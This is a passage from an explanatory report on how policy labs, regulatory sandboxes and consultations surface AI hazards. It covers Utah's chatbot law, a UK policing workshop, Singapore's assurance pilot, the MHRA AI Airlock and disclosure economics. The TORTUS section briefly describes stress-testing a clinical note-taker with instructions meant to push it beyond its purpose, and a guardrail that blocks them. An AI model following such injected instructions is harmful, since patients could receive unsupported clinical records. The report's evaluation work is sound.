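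This evidence is a participant's testimony, published by Vinnova, which funds such labs. The interview does not describe the two proposals, so outsiders can't judge how new they were. The agency's more conventional research also reached some of the people affected, since Soutukorva Swanberg and colleagues interviewed companies that supply disposable plastic. Still, Axelsson knew how the agency normally worked and could give a specific reason why the lab had done better.

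Axelsson also said that the method took a lot of time and that the agency could not afford to hire a design agency every time, so it planned to look for ways to do the work itself. The cost of other labs has varied widely. *A novel approach to expedite evidence to impact in pre-eclampsia* puts the cost of two health policy labs at £5,328 in Sierra Leone and £4,644 in Zambia, while the fishing-gear project received SEK 5.6 million over two years. A workshop costs far less than months of tests and interviews, but the longer work is probably better at finding habits that nobody mentions in a meeting.

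Cost also limits how many rules a government can examine in this way. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues question whether special workshops could be held on a large enough scale for the AI Act. They are more hopeful about work the Act already provides for, such as companies' assessments of their own systems, outside audits and sandboxes.

### RISE's work on the AI Act

Some knowledge comes out only through repeated contact. At RISE, the computer scientist Håkan Burden and the former judge Susanne Stenberg began to analyse the proposed AI Act in spring 2021. Their *Agile Approaches to Policy Development* describes a much looser process than a King's workshop, with no set routine and no deadline for reaching a conclusion. It therefore only loosely fits the usual idea of a lab as time-limited.

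Burden and Stenberg spent two weeks on a first analysis, which became the basis of RISE's formal reply to the Swedish government. They also emailed a summary to a representative of the car industry to ask whether it matched the industry's own reading. When the representative said it did, they turned the analysis into slides. For each meeting with a company or public authority, they picked the slides that suited its work and added examples. They presented their analysis, listened to the response and then discussed between themselves what to change. Each slide listed the articles of the Act it was based on, so that they could update it when negotiators in Brussels changed the text. The slides worked much like a boundary negotiating artifact, though Burden and Stenberg do not use the term.

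The meetings did change the analysis. Local and national authorities asked what the Act would mean for buying AI systems, which the proposal did not treat as a separate subject. Burden and Stenberg answered by combining provisions from different parts of the proposal. The answer matters to deployers because buying a system may be their best chance to demand information from its provider. But this is a finding about how to read the law, and Burden and Stenberg's paper does not describe any failure of an AI system that a company or authority disclosed to them.

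Burden and Stenberg stress that their work depended on trust, which "needed time to grow", even between the two of them. Burden once drafted a newspaper article about their analysis, but they did not send it because Stenberg, trained to weigh every word of a judgment, had not yet read all of the Act thoroughly and did not feel ready to publish. A nurse, a provider and an inspector who meet for a single day will probably find it harder to speak freely. RISE had a similar difficulty in its later workshops with market surveillance authorities.

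By 2022, government officials were asking Burden and Stenberg, among others, for comments before negotiating meetings. The pair also had their first paying customer, a private company that wanted help with the Act. The income let them continue, but it also gave them a reason to focus on questions that companies would pay to have answered.

### Handing over the findings

At the end of a lab, the convenor passes the findings to people who can act on them. The King's team usually condensed the discussion into a short brief or pamphlet, and after a lab on tooth decay it produced a one-page infographic. Busy officials are more likely to read a short document, but it has little room for the details of how a doctor works around a fault. An official who attended the lab may remember those details, but may later move to another job.

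Hinrichs-Krapels and colleagues suggest maintaining momentum by finding a person or team to champion an idea and asking participants for pledges for the next 6 to 12 months. They knew of only two labs out of 15 that had influenced a policy decision, but the true number may be higher because they tracked influence through citations of their reports and sometimes lacked the resources to follow up.

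The November 2017 policy lab on the Mental Health Act had better prospects than most because an independent review of the Act was already under way. About 22 participants spent a day on six areas of tension that the review had to resolve. The review team found the results useful and cited the lab's policy brief. Convenors probably have a better chance of influencing a decision if, before the lab begins, they find someone who has a use for the results.

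*Design och policylab* (2019), an interim study of Vinnova's labs that Vinnova commissioned from Linköping University, drew on interviews and workshops with participants in 12 projects. It found greater interest in experimental methods among officials and a community of people who advocated them. *Policy design labs and uncertainty* (2025), a summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), reports that labs can change policymaking on a small scale, but that the new methods also have to become established at higher levels of government.

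Officials normally don't have to use a lab's findings or reply to them. A US agency has to consider a nurse's letter to its consultation, so the letter may have a stronger legal claim to attention than a day of discussion in a lab. Participants could get round this by submitting the lab's report as a comment, if the consultation is still open. In the EU's AI sandboxes, the company and the authority write an exit report together, which other authorities can study. But as Deckenbrunnen and colleagues point out, several bodies collect and filter such evidence before it reaches the European Commission.

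Even officials who want to use a lab's findings may lose the chance. Axelsson meant to put the two proposals on plastic litter into the final report of a government commission. A Vinnova project list gives the lab's subject as plastic litter in the sea, which matches a commission the agency received in June 2017. If this was the same commission, its final report was never needed, because the government withdrew the commission on 24 January 2019 (Regeringen, *Återkallelse av uppdrag om nedskräpning samt uppdrag om insamling av förpackningsavfall*, 2019). EU countries had provisionally agreed on a single-use plastics directive a month earlier, and the government wanted to wait for the new requirements. The later lab on fishing gear dealt with rules under a single-use plastics directive, but Vinnova's summary of it does not mention the two proposals.

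## What hazards have labs and supervised trials of AI brought to light?

Policy labs and supervised trials of AI have so far reported three kinds of findings: hazards to people, unclear rules and compliance costs. A hazard is a way a system could hurt someone or treat them unfairly. An unclear rule leaves companies or officials unsure what the law requires, such as which vehicles count as self-driving. A compliance cost is the money or time needed to follow a rule, such as a permit fee. Regulators can use all three, but only the hazards help show whether a lab finds dangers that a formal consultation would miss.

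The categories overlap a little. If nobody knows how often a hospital must retest an AI system, the uncertainty is about a rule, but patients may be harmed if the system deteriorates between tests. A reasonable way to classify such a case is by whether anyone explained how a person could come to harm.

### Workshops and surveys

A simulation at the University Medical Center Groningen, in the Netherlands, mostly exposed unclear rules. The hospital wanted to know whether an AI sandbox of the kind the EU AI Act provides for would be useful inside a teaching hospital. Twenty experts in law, regulation, clinical care and technology worked through the cases of a tool to support proton therapy (a form of radiotherapy) and a tool that predicts fractures. They were unsure, for example, how the Act and the EU's Medical Device Regulation applied to updating and monitoring a model. They also raised CE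 certification (which a medical device needs before sale in the EU), explainability and links to electronic health records.

The group concluded that a sandbox would be premature without clearer guidelines and a mature process for checking compliance. The hospital could handle several of the problems with its existing systems. The organisers had set out to identify regulatory challenges, so they predictably reported doubts about regulation rather than clinical errors such as a wrong dose or a missed fracture.

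In Utah, a lab's work contributed to a law within a year. The state launched an Office of AI Policy in May 2024 to run its AI Learning Laboratory. The lab studies topics the office selects and can relax rules for companies that test products under agreed safeguards. The office chose mental health chatbots as the first topic. According to its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024), the office surveyed licensed professionals, went on a listening tour, formed panels and focus groups, and then began working on the text of a bill.

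Legislators introduced that bill, HB 452, on 10 February 2025, and it became law on 25 March, according to AGORA's database entry *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)*. Utah Policy's news release *Utah paves the way in AI governance* states that the office's recommendations became the bill, which passed unanimously. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, written outside the state government, also links the law to the office's early work on mental health.

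Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) require suppliers of mental-health chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is AI, and bar them from selling sensitive data or using conversations to target advertisements. A supplier that follows a detailed compliance policy gains a legal defence.

All three sorts of finding seem to have mattered in Utah. The rules on disclosure and advertising address hazards, since a distressed person might mistake software for a therapist, or a company might exploit what that person confided. Therapists who wanted to use AI faced unclear rules, and the office wrote them a 54-page guidance letter. The legal defence reduces a risk for companies that follow good practice.

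But the law's text does not show where its ideas came from. The same clause could have come from a therapist's account of a misled patient or from an official's reading of the news. The office also seems to have expected to propose a law when most of its research was still to be done. When the state set the office up, Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare* reported that a draft bill would probably circulate by the end of the year. The survey and focus groups may have shaped that bill considerably, but they do not explain why there was one.

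Nevada banned AI systems from providing mental healthcare in 2025, with fines of up to $15,000, according to a comparison of state laws by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. Utah's lab may have made the state's legislators more willing to allow chatbots under conditions, but it is equally possible that they would have preferred this approach anyway.

A British workshop on policing provides better evidence on hazards because its published results include the reasons participants gave. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes the one-day workshop, which covered 13 uses of AI, with racial bias as the main concern. The organisers invited about 45 people and 30 attended: 15 from the police, 11 community representatives and 4 academics. Small mixed groups rated each use as low, medium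 or unacceptable risk, gave their reasons and suggested checks. They completed 76 worksheets.

One proposal was for AI to review footage from officers' body-worn cameras for misconduct. Participants rather liked the idea, but pointed out that cameras are sometimes off, recording involves a buffer of at least 30 seconds, and an officer who behaves badly can choose when to record. Supervisors without time to watch the footage could therefore come to rely on software that misses the behaviour it was meant to find. This is close to frontline safety knowledge, because it concerns how officers use the cameras rather than how well the software analyses a recording.

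Participants also feared that automatic transcription of victims' statements would harm Black people through cultural misunderstandings, and they doubted that it would save time if somebody had to check everything. They worried that a tool for predicting who is at risk of domestic violence would learn from data in which Black women appear less vulnerable than they are. They objected to using arrest records in software that predicts where crime will happen, because more patrols in an area lead to more arrests there, which then seem to justify more patrols.

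It is hard to tell how many of these hazards the workshop participants discovered. Each group had an information sheet that listed known risks, and Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge that many of the concerns match earlier research. Researchers have known about the problem with arrest records for years, for instance. The point about the recording buffer probably came from someone who knew the equipment, but nobody can check because the organisers did not record the discussions.

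According to the paper's abstract, participants rejected three uses of AI outright, but this overstates their agreement. All four groups that rated using AI to predict reoffending found it unacceptable. Only three of five groups rejected AI advice on whether to continue an investigation, and only two of five rejected using AI to predict who will become a victim.

Hardly any of the concerns were about unclear rules or compliance costs, perhaps because the organisers invited police, communities and academics but not the companies that sell the systems. They also recruited mainly through the networks of the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme on racial disparities, so they did not hear from people who refuse to work with the police. Jorgensen and colleagues do not report that any police force changed its plans as a result.

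### Tests on working systems

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot is unusual because it started with deployers. The pilot began in February 2025. It paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. The deployers came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare, and 12 of the 17 applications were for internal users. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not only the language model inside it.

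The pilot's main lessons were about how to test AI, more than what went wrong. Standard sets of test questions rarely suited a particular application, so testers had to create new ones. Checking the final output was sometimes not enough, and testers also needed to look at intermediate steps. Many participants used one AI model to judge the output of another but warned that this had its own risks. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that human experts were essential at every stage.

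The pilot's design made some hazards hard to find. The deployers decided what to test, and most were interested in accuracy, content safety and compliance with their own industry's rules. Deployers that choose their own tests will mostly find errors where they already suspect them. The pilot also covered only technical testing and not organisational procedures, so it would probably have missed a mistake like the saving error at the London doctors' practice.

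The follow-up has the same emphasis. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, IMDA put out a starter kit of voluntary guidelines for consultation, covering four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. All four hazards are faults in the application, and none concerns how tired or busy staff use it. In July 2025 Singapore opened a longer-running testing scheme, described in Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*.

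The United Kingdom's AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has published much more detail. The MHRA regulates medical devices, including some AI software. A pilot from April 2024 to March 2025 included a Philips system that writes the conclusions of radiology reports, according to an MHRA press release. The MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* notes that one participant, Lenus Health, withdrew.

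The agency chose seven products from 51 applications for the second phase, which ended in March 2026. Three went through tests on data and a workshop, and the other four went through only a workshop. The table draws on the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

| Product | How participants examined it | A main finding | Sort of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS, an AI note-taker | Tests and workshop | Notes contain unsupported statements that could affect care | Hazard to people |
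| Safe Summarisation, NHS England's tool for discharge summaries | Tests and workshop | Replacing the underlying AI model may be a major or a minor change, depending on the model | Unclear rule |
| PANProfiler Colorectal, which analyses tissue samples for cancer | Tests and workshop | Companies cannot tell whether an improved version needs a new assessment, and may seek one unnecessarily | Unclear rule and compliance cost |
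| Octopath, which analyses tissue samples for cancer | Workshop | The share of cases it detected, about 91%, varied notably from week to week | Hazard to people |
| DeepX AI, which assesses possible skin cancers | Workshop | A good average could hide worse results on some skin tones | Hazard to people, anticipated but not measured |
| Eye2Gene, which detects genetic eye diseases | Workshop | With so few patients, it is hard to define when performance has become worse | Unclear rule |
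| Nu, a weight-loss coach from the company Numan | Workshop | Features that are low-risk separately may together make a medical device | Unclear rule |

Unclear rules are at least as common as hazards in this list. The MHRA built the programme around regulatory challenges, and the applicants were developers who wanted to know how the rules applied to them. Most also had little experience of their product in use. Prototypes or products that had not reached clinical testing made up 68 percent of the applications, and only 14 percent concerned products already on the market.

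Some of the unclear rules affect safety. If a company has to repeat a full assessment to release a small improvement, patients may have to use the worse version for longer. Nu, which its maker describes as a wellbeing product, shows the opposite danger. Workshop participants were comfortable with general advice on diet and exercise, but not with a future version that would explain a patient's blood tests and remember earlier conversations. Such a product could start to influence medical decisions without anyone having assessed it as a medical device.

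### A note-taker in real consultations

The Airlock's most detailed evidence of a hazard concerns the note-taker TORTUS. Doctors use it in general practice, hospitals and emergency care, and must review each draft before saving it. Its maker, TORTUS AI, wanted to know how often a draft contained something unsupported by the consultation that could affect the patient's care. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes the company's account.

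In one example, a draft stated that a patient had worked at a desk and had no known exposure to asbestos, though nothing in the software's transcript of the consultation supported this. A doctor who relied on it might overlook a lung disease caused by the patient's work. Another draft recorded advice that the patient was never given, to seek medical attention if symptoms got worse.

To count such errors, the company split each note into short passages and compared them with the transcript. It then used an AI model to assess whether each unsupported passage could change a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. One such passage was enough to flag the whole note.

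TORTUS AI also tested two safeguards. The Context Guardrail checks the background information a doctor can type in, and blocks instructions such as a request for a diagnosis. The Shell checks the draft note against the transcript and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The company tried every combination of the two, first on simulated consultations and then on real ones. During the real consultations, it ran a hidden copy of the software alongside the normal one so no experimental note could reach a patient's record.

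| Safeguards in use | Flagged notes, simulated consultations | Flagged notes, real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| The Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Context Guardrail significantly reduced the amount of flagged text in simulated consultations, but had no significant effect in real ones. The share of real notes that were flagged did fall from 39 to 30 percent when the guardrail worked alone, but the statistical test measured how much of each note the AI model flagged, which barely changed. TORTUS AI explains that it had added instructions to every simulated consultation to push the software beyond its purpose, which real users rarely try to do. The guardrail may still be useful against deliberate misuse, but the simulation had made it seem effective against everyday errors.

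Without safeguards, the simulated consultations produced more flagged notes than real ones, because of the added instructions. But with both safeguards on, the share of flagged notes was twice as high in real consultations. Real notes also varied much more in quality, which the company attributes to differences in sound quality, note templates and what users typed. A regulator who saw only the simulation would have been too confident in the finished product.

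The figure of 39 percent is not a rate of harm. Flagged passages made up only about 3 percent of the passages in an average note, and the test did not measure how many of them doctors would have corrected. The verdicts also came from an AI model, and NHS England's work on discharge summaries, elsewhere in the Airlock, confirmed that an AI judge is not sufficient on its own. The percentages are therefore better for comparing versions of TORTUS than for estimating danger to patients.

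TORTUS AI also has an interest in the results. The MHRA helped to shape the hypotheses and advised on methods, but the company ran the tests, analysed them and wrote the report. The company recommends considering a system for reducing hallucinations in all such products, and it already has one. But it also reported that one of its own safeguards failed and that a fifth of notes were still flagged with both safeguards switched on. These findings are more credible than its praise for The Shell, because a company has little reason to invent results that reflect badly on its own product.

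### Were the hazards new?

A formal consultation on the same subject ran while the Airlock firms were testing their products, so the two can be roughly compared. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, set up to advise the MHRA, held a call for evidence from December 2025 to 2 February 2026. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) summarises the 761 responses, of which 511 came from individuals and 238 from organisations. TORTUS AI did not finish its analysis until the spring, so the respondents could not have been repeating its results.

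Most of the hazards the Airlock identified were already known in general terms. Respondents to the call for evidence had mentioned hallucinations, performance that drifts over time, and staff who rely too much on AI. A charity asked for more clarity about equity and real-world impact, which is the concern behind the work on skin tones. The call itself had invited comments on people using AI systems beyond their original purpose, the problem that TORTUS AI examined.

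The Airlock did add detail that the consultation lacked. The summary of responses to the consultation gives no error rates, and it contains nothing as specific as the Airlock's finding that a safeguard worked in a simulation but failed in routine consultations, or its example of a draft that ruled out asbestos without evidence. A regulator who already knows that AI note-takers hallucinate can use such details to decide what a company should test and on whose consultations.

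The consultation's questions partly explain the difference. They asked whether the current rules were sufficient, how regulators should monitor AI after sale, and who should be liable for harm. None asked respondents to describe a failure. Such questions produce statistics about opinion. For example, HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73 percent of respondents considered the framework insufficient to ensure safety and performance. Free-text answers also had a 500-word limit.

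The consultation nevertheless revealed problems in daily practice that the Airlock could hardly have found by testing individual companies' software. Health professionals said that colleagues report too few safety incidents, partly because of their workload. Some did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report problems with medicines and medical devices to the MHRA, covers AI devices. An academic complained that suppliers give too little information to assess risks and benefits meaningfully.

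This seriously qualifies the idea that labs reach frontline safety knowledge and consultations do not. In this case, the trial produced precise knowledge about a product, largely from its provider, while the consultation revealed more about why hospitals fail to learn from errors. The mix of people and organisations that replied may partly explain this. Most of the individuals were patients, members of the public or health professionals, and 62 percent of the answers to a question about organisations came from organisations that do not develop healthcare AI.

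The comparison has weaknesses. The MHRA ran both exercises and published both summaries, and the consultation covered a much wider subject. Some organisations took part in both, including the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank that helped to run the Airlock's workshops. Consultation responses may also have described failures in detail that the summary left out. The evidence is enough to show that the hazards the Airlock found were mostly familiar in outline, but it cannot show what the respondents would have said if asked about failures.

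### What trials and discussions each miss

A trial can measure hazards that participants in a discussion can only worry about. In the policing workshop, for example, all three groups that rated live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, considered it a medium risk. They set sensible conditions, including transparency about actual levels of bias and checks on who is on the list, but they could not work out through discussion how biased a particular system was.

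In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused their use of the technology because a study they had commissioned found that it performed differently for Black people. The force had used a setting that prevented false matches of Black people, but at that setting the system was more likely to recognise wanted people who were Black than those who were not. Even an experienced group would have struggled to predict that a setting that protected innocent Black people would lead to unequal treatment of wanted people.

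In a discussion, by contrast, people can question whether anyone should build the system. The groups that rejected tools for predicting reoffending objected that the tools predict whether the police will arrest someone again, not whether that person will do harm, and that a prediction does nothing to prevent harm. Some suggested asking what would help a person to stop offending, such as housing or work. A trial would have reported how often the predictions were correct, which was not the groups' objection, and a good score might have made the tool look acceptable.

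People in a discussion can also describe how behaviour may change over months or years, which a short trial will miss. Participants in the Airlock's workshops warned that doctors may check drafts less carefully as they get used to a reliable note-taker. The programme report presents this as one of its main insights and advises companies to monitor human oversight throughout a product's life. The hazard is plausible, and respondents to the call for evidence also raised it, but the Airlock did not observe it. The supporting evidence is TORTUS's high accuracy and the opinions of the participants, who suggested measuring how long doctors spend reviewing drafts and how much they edit them.

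The workshop on TORTUS raised smaller practical points. A transcript leaves out what a patient communicates without words, and a patient may give contradictory information that someone has to sort out. Software can also mistranscribe an accent, writing "pain since C tea" when the patient said "pain since CT", meaning a scan. TORTUS AI had hoped the workshop would agree on a list of questions for deciding when a note went beyond its purpose, but the participants did not, and the company completed the list later. It thought some participants knew too little about the technology to discuss its errors, and many of the proposed features did not yet exist.

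The two methods therefore seem to work best together, with the discussion identifying hazards for the trial to measure. The Airlock was designed roughly this way, but its workshops took place in February 2026, after testing had begun, and the firms had only about five months for tests. Experts in the programme thought 6 to 12 months would be more suitable. A longer trial could have shown whether doctors spent less time on their reviews as they gained confidence in the software.

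Nearly all the accounts of these cases come from people who organised or took part in them. The Airlock is a partial exception, because the MHRA hired a research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate it. Woodnewton found that participants were very satisfied and valued the open discussion, though some thought the workshops were too theoretical or were dominated by people with more regulatory expertise. But Woodnewton mainly evaluated how well the programme ran. It did not compare the hazards found through the Airlock with those another method would have found, and none of the other cases had a comparison group either.

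Participants most wanted clearer guidance and changes in policy. The programme report makes 31 recommendations, including guidance on how to show that human oversight is meaningful and a review of how people report AI incidents. While the MHRA was writing its report, a draft regulation appeared that would allow some companies to plan updates in advance. Several Airlock participants wanted this change, but the timing does not show that the Airlock was responsible for it. The government has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026. The National Commission, which also drew on the Airlock's findings, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the MHRA says a cross-government response will follow separately.

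## Why would a firm tell a regulator about its own hazards?

TORTUS AI reported that one of its safeguards had no significant effect in real consultations, and the MHRA published the result. Competitors, customers and lawyers can use such an admission against a company, so a firm that makes one presumably expects something in return.

A deployer's gains are mostly practical. If doctors at the clinic with the AI note-taker explain why they cannot compare every draft with a transcript, officials may write a checking rule that a busy clinic can follow. The clinic may also get free guidance on the law and some goodwill if something later goes wrong. And it may want the regulator as an ally, because a provider can ignore a complaint about confused medicines more easily from one small customer than from a regulator. But an inspector may open an investigation, a patient who received the wrong medicine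 may use the clinic's account in a lawsuit, or a newspaper may print it.

Providers face a similar choice. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) examines what might attract them to an EU sandbox or put them off. Participants receive an exit report, which can speed up the later assessment of their system but does not certify legal compliance. Some may join because they fear missing a risk that somebody will later call foreseeable. But they may have to show algorithms and trade secrets to officials who also deal with their competitors. Those officials can suspend the tests if they find a serious risk, and must then inform the EU's AI Office. A company with enough money can avoid this scrutiny by paying for private testing. Ahern's analysis draws on the law and earlier research, so it is better evidence of what firms could reasonably fear than of how they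 behave.

The officials have a duty of confidentiality, and Spain promises to keep business secrets shared in its AI sandbox confidential permanently. This protects a firm from its competitors, but not from the regulator it tells.

### The employee and the employer

A clinic learns of a near miss only if the person who saw it tells someone, and that person's interests may differ from the clinic's. A manager may want to report a fault in the provider's software, while a doctor who signed drafts without reading them would rather nobody looked into it. Or a nurse may want to report a wrong dose, while the manager prefers to keep quiet because he is negotiating a discount with the provider. The nurse risks blame or dismissal, and gains little from a better rule beyond an easier working day.

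A regulator usually learns of a hazard only if an employee tells the employer and the employer then tells the regulator. If either stays silent, a lab is less likely to detect the hazard. The first step is already unreliable, since health professionals told the MHRA's consultation that colleagues report too few incidents. A convenor who invites "the clinic" will probably get someone the manager has chosen. If the manager comes too, a nurse may describe the official procedure instead of what the staff do.

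### When the regulator can check

Two economics papers from 1981 concluded that people will reveal private information when others can check their claims. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, they assume the box is empty. Even a seller with few apples therefore does best to reveal the number.

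In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) applies similar reasoning to a regulated firm that tries to influence a regulator by choosing which facts to provide. If disclosure costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator assumes that whatever the firm withholds is very unfavourable, so the firm does best to disclose everything. For example, a regulator who knows that a clinic logs every correction to its AI drafts can ask for the log and treat a refusal as a bad sign.

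This reasoning fails when the regulator cannot tell whether the firm knows anything. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that managers cannot prove they know nothing, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give an equation for the point at which such a manager stops disclosing.

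Suppose a hazard's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a firm wants the regulator to believe its hazard is mild. If the regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the firm knows nothing, a firm that does know will disclose a hazard with a severity of up to about 0.59 and withhold anything worse. If the regulator puts that chance at 10 percent, the cut-off rises to about 0.76. Because the firm withholds the most serious hazards in both cases, a lab that hears only about small problems may be dealing with safe systems or with firms that are hiding the worst.

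In *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, the accounting researchers Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter find the same pattern for financial risk. In their model, managers disclose low risks and withhold high ones, and they disclose more when investors think managers are likely to know the risk.

Firms that deploy AI can often plead ignorance of its hazards. A clinic that keeps no record of near misses can plausibly say it has not noticed any, which gives it a reason not to start recording them. The EU AI Act may help by requiring deployers to monitor high-risk systems, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance.

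Silence can also have an innocent explanation. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that the risks of disclosure, such as provoking a lawsuit or helping a competitor, vary between firms, and outsiders cannot see them. A silent firm may therefore be protecting a valuable secret rather than hiding a dangerous product. They also found many negative surprises in companies' earnings forecasts, which simpler models cannot explain. Firms evidently do volunteer bad news sometimes, although in this case they were telling investors rather than regulators.

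A government could penalize firms more heavily for staying silent, but theorists disagree about how this would affect disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses Dye's earlier result that higher damages may reduce voluntary disclosure, and finds that they can increase it when the model accounts for the passage of time. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) suggests that heavy penalties make managers less likely to hide very bad news, but investors still worry that managers will withhold early warnings of milder trouble in the hope that conditions improve. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) studies cases in which people reveal good evidence immediately and delay bad evidence. All three papers use mathematical models, and none is about AI. But a near miss is an early warning, and a policy lab that lasts a day or a few months may end before a firm decides to mention it.

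### When the regulator cannot check

An official can inspect a log but can't as easily verify a manager's claim that doctors rarely sign drafts unread. Economists call such claims "cheap talk" because making them carries no penalty and nobody can check them. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can still convey some information if the two sides want similar things. The speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that range can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer.

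Suppose again that severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The regulator wants the strength of its response to match the severity, while the firm wants a response 0.05 lower. For a hazard of severity 0.60, the firm would like a response of 0.55. It still wants some response, perhaps because it would like the provider to fix the fault.

Exact figures would not be credible, because if the regulator believed them, the firm would report a hazard of 0.60 as 0.55. The regulator would learn to add 0.05, the firm would subtract more, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the figures. Broad categories can remain credible because they don't let the firm understate a hazard slightly. It would have to report the hazard a whole category lower, and for most hazards the regulator's response would then be weaker than even the firm wants.

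Two conditions set the limits of the categories. The regulator responds to each category with its midpoint, the average severity of the hazards in it. At the border between two categories, the firm must like both responses equally, so the response it wants there must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Together, these conditions make each category narrower than the one below it by four times the gap between the two sides, or 0.2 in this example. The algebra is in Dean's lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2017).

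If there are three categories and the lowest has width *w*, the widths are *w*, *w* − 0.2 and *w* − 0.4. They must add up to 1, so *w* is 0.533 and the cut-offs are 0.533 and 0.867. Four categories are impossible, because the highest would have a width of −0.05.

| What the firm reports | Severity of the hazard | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| Serious | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.700 |
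| Critical | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

At a severity of 0.533, for example, the firm wants a response of 0.483, which is equally far from 0.267 and 0.700.

"Minor" is the least informative message because it covers more than half the range. A regulator should therefore ask more questions after a reassuring answer than after an alarming one. Still, even these three crude messages reduce the regulator's average squared error by about 81 percent compared with hearing nothing.

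The firm can convey less information as its interests diverge from the regulator's. With a gap of 0.1, it can credibly send only two messages, one for hazards below 0.7 and one for hazards above. At a gap of 0.25 or more, the upper category disappears, so the firm conveys nothing. Communication can fail even when interests are close, because if the regulator ignores everything the firm says, the firm has no reason to say anything meaningful.

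Nobody has measured this gap for real deployers, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism. The gap probably depends on the subject. A clinic may be frank about a fault in the provider's software, because it wants the fault fixed, but much less frank about doctors who do not read their drafts.

A firm may reveal less to a regulator that has its own source of information. Moreno de Barreda (2010) shows this for experts advising a decision-maker in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*. Consulting several people can help, and Lu (2017) finds it desirable to choose those with small and opposite biases. A lab can also let officials check a firm's claims, for instance by having one watch a doctor use the note-taker.

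### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has tried to solve both the firm's problem and the employee's. In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet crashed in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The crash helped prompt the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to set up a hazard-reporting programme in April 1975. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), most aviation organisations opposed it. Their members had helped with an earlier FAA study of near collisions, and believed that the agency had manipulated or left out the data.

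The FAA then asked NASA to handle the reports as an "honest broker". After the FAA also offered reporters anonymity and immunity and made some further changes, the organisations agreed to recommend the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which started in 1976. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the system's later success came from NASA's independence and how much from the other concessions.

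The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can send NASA a report. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. It removes identifying details from the rest and sends reporters back the slip with their name on it. The FAA cannot use these reports in enforcement, and states that NASA has never breached their confidentiality.

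Analysts can still ask follow-up questions by telephoning the reporter before they remove the name to make the report anonymous. In 1979 about 16 percent of reports needed such a call, and analysts reached roughly 70 percent of those reporters.

The immunity is limited. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA has not found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The immunity does not apply if the case involves a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

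The original waiver was more generous, since one report could protect everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish what he called "blanket immunity". The FAA believed the waiver stopped it from enforcing its rules properly. Aviation groups protested, and Bond modified the plan.

ASRS had received more than 1.8 million reports by 2021 and was receiving about 100,000 a year, according to its director (Hooey, 2021). Some have led to repairs. In 1979, for example, an alert based on reports prompted a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery in wet weather. When an advisory group evaluated the system that year, aviation organisations described significant safety benefits, but the FAA's responses were largely negative.

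The waiver also affects what people report. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association says that pilots often file a report to get the waiver. The reports therefore probably include too many incidents in which somebody feared a penalty and too few hazards that involved no violation. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports, and according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20 percent enter the database. The number of reports cannot show how common a hazard is, though a single report can give someone a reason to inspect a runway.

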